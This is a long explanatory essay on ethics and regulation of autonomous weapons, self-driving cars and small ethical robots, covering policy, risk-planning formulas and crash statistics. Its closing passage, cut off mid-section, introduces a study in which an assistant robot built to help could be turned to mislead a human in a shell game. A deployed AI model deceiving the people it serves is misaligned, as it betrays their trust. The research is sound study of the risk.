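Critics' first objection is that a robot may misidentify its target. The governor relies on the statement "this is an enemy fighter", so if that statement is false, the governor can follow every rule and still authorize the killing of a civilian. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and prominent opponent of autonomous weapons, points out that the law has no definition of a civilian that a program could apply. Combatants are easier to define, but in many wars they don't wear uniforms.

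Even recognition software that seems accurate can produce a list of targets made up mostly of civilians, because most people in a town are civilians. Suppose a town has 980 civilians and 20 fighters, and the software labels 95% of each group correctly. It will correctly identify 19 fighters but also label 49 civilians as fighters, so nearly three-quarters of the people on its list will be civilians.

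Arkin answers that a robot can require more certainty before it targets someone. With a stricter threshold that caught only 12 of the fighters and mislabelled one civilian in a thousand, it would wrongly target about one civilian for every 12 fighters. This is a fair reply, and a frightened soldier could not easily do the same. However, the designers would have to know the error rate in that particular town, where the fighters have good reason to look like civilians.

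In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) gives an example from his time as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan. In August 2009, his platoon was twenty hours into a mountain firefight when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to shoot, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded.

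Ramos concludes that people must keep the decision to kill, but the incident he describes also supports Arkin's argument. An elite unit with air support and three agreeing sources made a terrible mistake, and Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the sources might have prevented it. But a governor given the same three reports would have had no basis for blocking the action. The incident is better evidence for software that advises a commander than for either soldiers or robots deciding alone.

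The two men also disagree about where autonomy might be acceptable. Arkin limits his proposal to narrow missions alongside human soldiers, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a demilitarized zone. Ramos would accept autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to cause mistakes, but not in close ground combat. He describes a child crouching by a road who might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Clearing rooms seems to pose the same problem. Guarding a demilitarized zone is a better candidate for autonomy because hardly anyone has a lawful reason to be there, although a defector or a lost farmer might enter.

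### Proportionality as a calculation

Sharkey argues in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that step 5 of the governor solves only the easy part of the proportionality problem, which is to keep collateral damage low by choosing the right weapon and aiming it well. The hard part is to decide whether to use lethal force at all in a given situation, which means weighing civilian lives against a military gain.

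Suppose a missile would destroy a vehicle and probably kill one bystander, while a bomb would destroy it and probably kill four. A program can choose the missile, but deciding whether one death is excessive also requires an estimate of the vehicle's military value. That depends on who is inside, what they were about to do and what other options the commander has. In the notation above, somebody has to supply L(m) even though the software computes C(w).

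Arkin does not really dispute this. In his design, people settle the military importance of a target before the mission, and he notes that armed forces already use software to estimate collateral damage. The governor therefore applies a human judgement about proportionality rather than making its own. This answers the charge that he has reduced ethics to arithmetic, but the value people set may be wrong by the time of the attack, for example if the commander has got out of the targeted vehicle and his driver is taking the family to market. The duty to take precautions requires an attacker to notice such changes and call off the strike.

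Arkin concedes that the technology is not ready. He has supported a moratorium until robots can meet the standard, but opposes a permanent ban because he thinks there could be a moral duty to use robots if they spared more civilians.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine, before using it, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe a method or require states to publish the result.

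When lawyers review a rifle, they can leave the soldier who aims it to distinguish fighters from civilians. If a weapon selects its own targets, they must also judge how well it makes that distinction where the military plans to use it. They can't judge this from the specifications alone, so they need test results.

The United States is outside the protocol but has conducted legal reviews of weapons since 1974. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes these reviews from two other processes often confused with them. The legal review assesses whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully. A senior policy review checks whether an autonomous weapon meets the Pentagon's own requirements, and test and evaluation establishes what the weapon can do. All three draw on much the same evidence.

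Wood and Hamilton think learned components severely strain this system. Armies want to retrain models on fresh battlefield data, but even a small change to the data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Testing one version can take longer than producing the next. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, which could choose to consult them during development. This would probably catch some faults earlier and more cheaply, but each retrained model would still need testing.

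### Directive 3000.09

The policy review comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) explains that the directive classifies a weapon by what it does. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention.

The central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise this judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release the weapon, so a person need not approve every shot. Developers must also verify and validate the system and test it under realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon should finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise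 stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials review a covered weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

Many weapons are exempt from this senior review. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists several defensive types, including supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles to protect a base. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, so the most demanding check in American policy went unused for at least its first seven years. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of granting a waiver and give its reasons, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

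The directive is under revision. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. The memorandum criticizes "undue bureaucracy" but also calls for reliable, controllable AI and standard testing methods. Wood and Hamilton were still using the existing review as their running example on September 23.

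People disagree about what the update should cover. CSIS wants the definition to include the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns drones to them, since the decision to strike increasingly happens there. This seems right for verification too, because a test of the drone alone would show whether it hits the building it is assigned, but not whether that building was a lawful target.

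The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed writing much of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. The committee's draft, finished on June 10, makes the phrase somewhat more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the weapon record the targets it selected and the logic it used. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses, which would give reviewers the kind of evidence they now lack. However, the office that would have to confirm how the weapons perform under realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, and such testing is expensive.

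Allies describe the human role in different terms. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, reports that Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and elsewhere speaks of meaningful human control, while NATO's principles refer to appropriate levels of judgement and care. Engineers cannot determine from these phrases how many seconds an operator needs or how many weapons one person can properly supervise.

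### Measuring how hard a mission is

A review needs some standard for deciding that a weapon is ready for a particular mission. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme that tries to supply one, called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, or ASIMOV. (It has no connection with Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark for robots.)

The programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform in it. A strike on a warship far out at sea would presumably score low on difficulty, and a strike on a sniper in an occupied block of flats would score high. Testers could then approve a weapon for missions up to a certain difficulty instead of declaring it ethical or unethical in general. To explore the range between such cases, the contractors are building software that generates many variations of a scenario,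 according to DARPA's *ASIMOV* programme page. Advisers on ethical, legal and social questions guide the work. The programme does not develop weapons or algorithms for them.

DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, each for a different approach, with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the effort "wildly aspirational" and said nobody knew whether it was possible. Neither the announcement nor the programme page includes a score for any mission or system, so on the public evidence ASIMOV is still a research plan.

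Even a crude scale of this kind would be useful, because reviewers could compare weapons and see which features of a scenario cause trouble. Its validity is harder to establish, because someone has to decide which scenarios are more difficult, and experts may disagree most about the most important cases. DARPA also makes adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the work. That is a reasonable military value, but a commander can intend something unlawful, and a good measure would have to give a system credit for refusing to carry it out.

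### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument without deciding in advance what kind it would be. The Dutch chair produced a draft and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

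Two proposals followed in October 2026. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days of negotiations in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

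The review conference in Geneva accepted neither plan in full. On November 21 it extended the experts' work through 2027 and 2028 and told them to develop an instrument. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the parties put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and in an earlier paper it had asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests.

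Supporters of a treaty answer that the existing law was not written with automated targeting in mind. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument, although according to Jurist, that figure includes states that are merely open to negotiating one.

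Russia's argument is correct insofar as distinction and proportionality apply to every weapon, but those duties do not specify how much human control an attack requires, how reliable a recognizer must be, or what evidence a state must have before it fields one. A new instrument could set these requirements, and even a voluntary one would give weapons reviewers a standard to test against. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The experts are to recommend a legal form once they have a text, and the parties will then need consensus again to adopt it.

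## Automated vehicles and the distribution of risk on the road

An automated car's software affects who gets hurt when something goes wrong. For years, public debate about this centred on crash dilemmas. Suppose the car's brakes fail as it approaches a crossing. It will kill three pedestrians if it stays in its lane, or its only passenger if it swerves into a concrete barrier.

The best-known study of such cases is the Moral Machine, a website built by Edmond Awad and colleagues, who published their results in 2018. Visitors chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash, one if the car stayed on course and one if it swerved. The team varied the number, species, age, sex, fitness and social status of the potential victims, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The team then compared answers across many scenarios to measure how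 much each feature affected people's choices.

The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. VICE reported that participants tended to spare humans over animals, the young over the old, and larger groups over smaller ones. The countries fell into three broad clusters, and the preference for the young was weaker in the cluster that included many Asian countries.

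These answers are a weak guide to how a car should behave. The participants were volunteers who happened to find the website, and many were young men. The format also forced them to choose between victims. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later offered people the option of treating everyone equally, most took it.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already rejected some of these preferences in 2017. Its ninth rule prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The rule also forbids offsetting one victim against another, although the commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission also said that people who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice those who do not. In 2021 Germany added the ban on weighing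 personal features to its road traffic law.

The ban also has a practical advantage. A car that favoured children would have to estimate ages from camera images in a fraction of a second, so it could misclassify a short adult or a tall child.

### From dilemmas to small risks

Many engineers and philosophers object that dilemmas misdescribe driving. A real car can almost never predict with certainty that one manoeuvre will kill three people and another will kill one. But it makes thousands of choices a day that slightly raise or lower the danger to particular people, even if its planner never encounters a dilemma. When it overtakes a cyclist, for example, moving further out makes the cyclist safer but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic.

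This objection changes the ethical question but doesn't remove it. Someone must still decide how much danger a passenger should accept for a cyclist's sake, and the manufacturer has a reason to favour the passenger, who is the customer. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) cites research showing that people have a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect them at all costs, and presents a planner that takes everyone's risk into account.

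They define the risk R to a person as the probability p of a collision multiplied by the harm H it would do:

R = p × H

Harm runs from 0 for a collision that injures nobody to 1 for the greatest possible harm. A 2% chance of a collision with harm 0.5 is therefore a risk of 0.010. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. The harm estimate depends mainly on how abruptly the collision would change a person's velocity. For a collision between A and B, the change for A is:

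Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × (their relative speed)

If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's velocity changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. Geisslinger and colleagues estimate harm from this change using a curve fitted to American crash records, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and people without that protection. They leave out age, sex and other personal characteristics, as the German rule requires.

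The planner works in four steps, which it repeats as the car moves:

1. It generates many possible trajectories and calculates each road user's risk under each one.
2. It sorts the trajectories by validity. A trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is available only if nothing better exists.
3. It gives each of the best available trajectories a cost. In normal driving this covers risk, comfort and progress towards the destination, but if no valid trajectory exists, it covers only risk.
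4. It chooses the trajectory with the lowest cost.

A risk limit of zero would not work, because a car allowed no risk could never move in traffic. In one example, the planner stays behind a cyclist because it calculates that overtaking would exceed the limit. For risks below the limit, four more principles determine how the planner compares them.

| Principle | Effect on the cost |
|---|---|
| Minimise overall risk | Adds the average risk across all road users |
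| Treat people equally | Adds the average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| Protect the worst-off | Adds the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | Discounts the risk to people who created the danger |

The responsibility discount never reaches 100%, so the car always gives some weight to a pedestrian who runs into the road. Geisslinger and colleagues also assign drivers some responsibility simply because their vehicles are heavy and fast. They acknowledge that blame is harder to judge than this, since a pedestrian may be running from an attacker.

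### Two trajectories compared

Suppose a car can choose between two trajectories that affect three people.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory A | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Trajectory B | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

Option A has the lowest total risk, so a rule that minimises total risk would select it. A rule that protects the person at greatest risk would select option B, which halves that person's risk but slightly raises the total. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.008 per person would exclude A before the options were compared.

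The equality principle also favours B. Under A, the differences in risk between the three pairs of people are 0.008, 0.008 and 0, an average of about 0.0053. Under B, everyone faces the same risk. The average risk is about 0.0047 under A and 0.0050 under B. With only these two terms, A would score better only if the designers gave overall risk more than 16 times the weight of equality.

The planner's term for the worst-off uses the greatest harm rather than the greatest risk. Person 1's risk of 0.01 under A could be a 2% chance of harm 0.5, with nobody else able to suffer more than that. Under B, one person could face a 0.625% chance of harm 0.8, a risk of 0.005. The term would then favour A, because 0.5 is less than 0.8. Protecting the worst-off can therefore mean choosing either trajectory, depending on whether the worst-off person is the one in most danger or the one who would suffer most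 in a crash.

The scale of the terms also matters, because even with equal weights, one principle can determine nearly all the decisions. In this example, a difference of 0.3 in possible harm outweighs differences of a few thousandths in risk, so a planner with equal weights would choose A. The design includes an exponent that shrinks the harm term, but it would have to be about 24 here for the planner to choose B.

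### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others built to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that did not consider risk. Both planners that considered risk were safer for everyone than the standard one. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists by more than it increased the risk to the car.

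This comparison covers only the 100 highest risks for each group, since nearly all the others were close to zero. The simulated crashes gave weaker support, because total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. The team attributed this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the team left responsibility out of the test. The results show that a planner can shift risk in the intended direction in simulation, but not that it would do so among people who react to the car.

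Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights only as an example and want society to set the actual weights. Planners commonly define risk as potential harm to the automated car itself. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users when it minimises risk. To inform the choice of weights, a regulator could use such a planner to compare the manoeuvre that minimises the passenger's risk with the one that minimises the cyclist's, though someone would still have to choose between the two.

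### A safe distance without weights

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, avoids weighing one person's risk against another's. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed it in 2017. They defined what a car must do so that it never causes a crash for which it is to blame. The central rule sets a minimum distance behind the car in front:

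d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at a rate of up to *a*, and afterwards it brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_max. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero.

In this example, one car follows another, both travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it can accelerate at up to a = 2 m/s². It then brakes at b_min = 4 m/s² or harder, while the front car can brake at up to b_max = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car travels up to 10.25 metres and reaches up to 21 metres per second. It then needs up to about 55.1 metres to stop. The front car can stop in 25 metres, so the minimum distance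 between them is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

If the rear car starts at least that far back and responds as the model requires, it cannot hit the front car unless the front car brakes harder than the model assumes. RSS has similar rules for cutting in, right of way and places where the view is blocked. A car must also avoid a crash that someone else would cause if it can do so without causing another.

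The guarantee depends on the assumed braking rates. If both cars could brake at 8 metres per second squared, the required distance would fall to about 13 metres. On ice, neither distance would be safe. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors measure the distance and both speeds correctly. It does not cover every crash, since a car can obey all the rules and still be hit from behind.

RSS also involves ethical choices. A cautious assumption about braking protects the people in front, but it slows traffic and leaves gaps that other drivers will cut into. Choosing b_min is therefore partly a decision about how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility. Geisslinger and colleagues try to make that decision explicit by setting a maximum acceptable risk.

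### When a traffic rule needs an exception

Some ethical decisions on the road require a car to depart from a rule that is normally sound. For example, a car 2 metres wide may catch up with a cyclist in a lane 3.3 metres wide with a solid centre line. If the cyclist's outer handlebar is 1.1 metres from the kerb, a car that stays in the lane will pass with 20 centimetres to spare. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph, which would put the car 1.3 metres over the line.

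If crossing a solid white line were simply banned, the car could only follow the cyclist or pass dangerously close. British law lets drivers cross the line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less if the road is clear. In the terms used for care robots, this exception is a defeater with two conditions, and the car has to measure both. If the cyclist is doing 12 mph, the exception does not apply, and the car should wait even though many human drivers would overtake.

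The exception also redistributes risk. Crossing the line gives the cyclist room but endangers the passengers and anyone coming the other way, so the exception requires a clear road. Other exceptions depend on authority, as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes work to develop "moral traffic agents" that handle ambiguous rules and competing goals, but lawmakers also need to clarify the ambiguous rules.

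### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. It requires a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must consider when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The Department for Transport notes that "careful and competent" is already the legal standard for human driving.

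The government published a draft on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to the law firm CMS, the consultation closed on 9 September, and the government does not appear to have issued a final version. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. The department regards this as higher than the average driver's standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought it was too low.

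The draft's ten principles cover matters such as obeying traffic law, controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards and interacting safely with people at particular risk. The sixth comes closest to addressing how risk is distributed. It calls for vehicles to minimise risk to occupants and other road users and to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A planner that made passengers safer by endangering cyclists would probably not meet this principle, although the draft does not define "disproportionate".

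The department prefers to assess behaviour and decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It argues that early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, and that crash figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. Dutch officials are considering a more concrete behavioural benchmark, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

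This is reasonable for the first vehicles but less reasonable for a large fleet. An examiner can see whether a car gives a cyclist room on a test route, but only records from many journeys can reveal a small extra risk to cyclists. The Act does require the transport secretary to report on the fleet's performance every year.

### The UN regulation

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) also describes the rules as approved. However, the forum's vote did not bring them into force. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to governments on 30 July as draft Regulation No. 185, which will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties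 to the underlying treaty object within six months. The regulation was therefore still a draft in early December 2026 and can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

The regulation would cover cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles. It would require them to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", which is close to the standard in Britain's draft. Manufacturers would also need a safety management system, test evidence and a structured safety argument. The most detailed public crash data come from the United States, which is not a party to the treaty.

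### How often driverless cars crash

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes both its crashes and its driverless mileage, which makes it possible to calculate its crash rate. Other American operators must report crashes but not miles, so nobody outside those companies can calculate theirs.

The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers took federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases in which the automation was not engaged. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that test, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. The researchers compared Waymo's crash rate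 with that of human drivers in the same cities and years.

Waymo uses a longer period and different outcomes. It compares its crashes with police-reported human crashes in the areas where it operates, and adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most. For the injury comparison, it also adjusts for the roughly one-third of human injury crashes that are not reported to the police.

| | IIHS | Waymo |
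|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 271.3 million, through June 2026 |
| Crashes a person would report to police | 68% fewer | Not the headline measure |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | Not given | 95% fewer |

The two injury figures agree closely but are not fully independent, since IIHS relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports written by the operators. IIHS also had to judge which crashes counted, but this is unlikely to explain the whole result. If it had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, or 128, the rate would still have been about 36% below the human one. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

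Both comparisons have limits. Neither includes driverless travel on freeways, and freeways and interstates account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Driverless cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined crashes from all American operators and found that 52% of those in driverless operation involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of the driverless cases injured someone, compared with 66% of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised their figure to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

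That adjustment concerns the severity of crashes, so it does not mean that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage is an illusion. Waymo points out that its figures include injuries to anyone involved, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed, which do not depend on having a passenger, also fell by 82%. This answers the strongest version of the objection well, though empty cars still have some effect on the injury figures.

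Jang also found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them, whereas human drivers did each equally often. One weakness in the evidence is that operators' accounts of crashes can conflict with data on the point of contact. The contact data indicated that the automated car had done the striking in 26 crashes, but when Jang used a language model to read the operators' accounts, the results matched the contact data in only seven. Jang attributes this to the way operators frame their accounts, and therefore based the main result on the contact data.

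### Two failures

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her before it stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres underneath it. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month, partly because Cruise had not been open with regulators about the dragging.

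Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers others. But the rule needed an exception for when a person is under the car, and the car needed a way to detect that. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look.

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The Verge (2026) reported that the car was travelling at about 17 mph and, by Waymo's account, braked to about 6 mph before impact. The child reported minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. Waymo said that, based on its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

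If that estimate is right, the car reacted better than a person would have, but 17 mph may still have been too fast outside a school when children were arriving. A careful driver might have expected a child to run out and slowed down beforehand. In terms of British law's two adjectives, the car may have been more competent than a human driver but less careful.

### What a low crash rate shows

The figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same city streets. Anyone who wants to keep the cars off those streets therefore has to account for the people who would be hurt as a result. People outside the cars benefit too. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, 86% fewer that injure cyclists and 82% fewer that injure motorcyclists.

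These comparisons do not show that the cars meet the British standard, because they measure the cars against the average driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate an equivalent crash rate for attentive, sober drivers, since nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. It also does not yet report deaths separately, because its cars have not driven enough miles for a statistically reliable comparison.

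A crash rate also misses bad driving that hurts nobody. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses at least 19 times. None of the cars hit a child, so the incidents added nothing to the injury figures, but the law prohibits passing a stopped school bus because doing so endangers children even when none is hit. Waymo recalled the software. A car that repeatedly passed cyclists with 20 centimetres to spare could also go a long time without injuring anyone.

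A low total also doesn't show who bears the remaining risk. In 100,000 encounters like the earlier example, with a cyclist as Person 1 each time, Trajectory A would produce an expected 1,400 units of harm, 1,000 of them to cyclists. Trajectory B would produce an expected 1,500 units, 500 of them to cyclists. A regulator who looked only at the total would prefer the planner that chose Trajectory A, even though it would do twice as much harm to cyclists.

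## Choosing an action by predicted harm or by learned duties

Geisslinger and colleagues' driving planner chooses among trajectories by predicting who could be hurt on each one. The roboticist Alan Winfield had already built a similar idea into small laboratory robots in Bristol. The robots of computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson instead score actions against duties such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy, then rank the actions by a principle learned from ethicists' verdicts.

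### Simulating every action

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a "consequence engine" that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. It takes as input the robot's possible next actions and the position and heading of everyone nearby.

1. The engine takes one action and simulates the robot carrying it out while everyone else continues as before.
2. It gives each actor's outcome a danger score, such as 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into a hole.
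3. It repeats this for every action on the list.
4. A rule compares the scores. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action or actions with the lowest score for the human.

The output is a shortlist from which the controller picks. Suppose a woman is walking towards an open hole and the robot has three options:

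| Action | Robot's score | Woman's score | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | She falls into the hole |
| Go ahead and left | 0 | 10 | She falls into the hole |
| Go ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into her before she reaches it |

Going right has the lowest harm score for her, 4, so the robot goes right and bumps into her. A governor that could only block harmful actions would have blocked the collision, and she would have fallen.

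The rule has a gap, though. Suppose the woman is standing safely to one side, and the robot can stand still (0 for both), drive into the hole (10 for the robot, 0 for her) or bump into her (4 for both). Her scores are not all equal, so the rule selects every action that scores 0 for her, including the one that destroys the robot. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, avoid this in a version they wrote for formal proof. Let H(a) and R(a) be the human's and the robot's scores under action a:

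A₁ = the actions with the lowest H(a)

A₂ = the actions in A₁ with the lowest R(a)

The robot chooses from A₂, so here it stands still. Its own safety counts only between actions that are equally good for the human.

### One victim and two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm with a virtual hole 60 cm square. One e-puck, called A, had the engine, and others stood in for humans. The stand-ins could not detect the hole but steered away from obstacles, so A could save them by getting in their way. An overhead system tracked every robot's position, and a laptop ran the simulations about 600 times faster than real time. It could simulate 300 seconds in the half-second between decisions, enough to follow about 30 actions for ten seconds each.

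Dennis and colleagues explain that the physical robot added up weighted scores instead of using the if-then rule. The scores covered how close an action took A to its goal, whether it endangered A or a "human", and how close it brought A to the "human".

When alone, A always avoided the hole. When one "human" headed for the hole, A intercepted it in every run and then continued to its own goal. In the third trial, two "humans" headed for the hole from the same distance. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one of them in about 19 (58%), including both in about 3 (9%), and saved neither in the other 14.

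A could save one "human" every time, but when there were two, it often saved neither. The engine starts afresh every half-second and keeps no record of its last choice. When two victims are in equal danger, their scores are nearly the same, and a slight change in position can reverse which is higher. A turns towards one, then the other, until it is too late to reach either. Winfield's blog post *On internal models, part 2* (2014) describes one such run as having "really great dithering".

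Most of the successes came from noise. The robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first, and A went to that victim. A then saved the other if enough time remained.

If the robot had picked one victim at random and stuck to that choice, it would probably have saved at least one in nearly every run. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out such a rule because they thought the choice should be made on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but in a product, leaving the rule out would also be a design decision, and a worse one than almost any tie-break.

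### Humanoid robots and a one-line change

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the idea to Nao robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. They took the robot's priorities from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, then obedience, then self-preservation. One Nao had the engine and another played the human. The code stayed the same in all four tests.

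| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its goal is dangerous; nobody is at risk and there is no order | Went to the safe location instead |
| The "human" orders it to the dangerous location | Obeyed |
| The "human" walks towards danger | Intercepted, although this took it closer to the danger |
| The same, but with an order to go elsewhere | Intercepted first, then carried out the order |

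This version considered at most five destinations at a time. It changed course only if the best option beat the next best by at least 0.2, so that noise in the scores would not make it switch back and forth. This margin might also stop the dithering, since the robot would keep going towards one victim unless the other's need became clearly greater. But the robot would then save whichever victim's danger it detected first, and the engineers would have settled the ethical question without discussing it. None of the four tests included a second victim.

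The same machinery can also do harm. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had two Nao robots, one as an assistant and the other as a "human", play a version of the shell game, in which a player must guess which cup hides a ball. Two buttons on the floor served as the cups, and only the assistant received the right answer. It could do nothing, go to either button, or point to either one, and its model was built on the assumption that the "human" would follow its pointing.

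The software scored how well each player would end up:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

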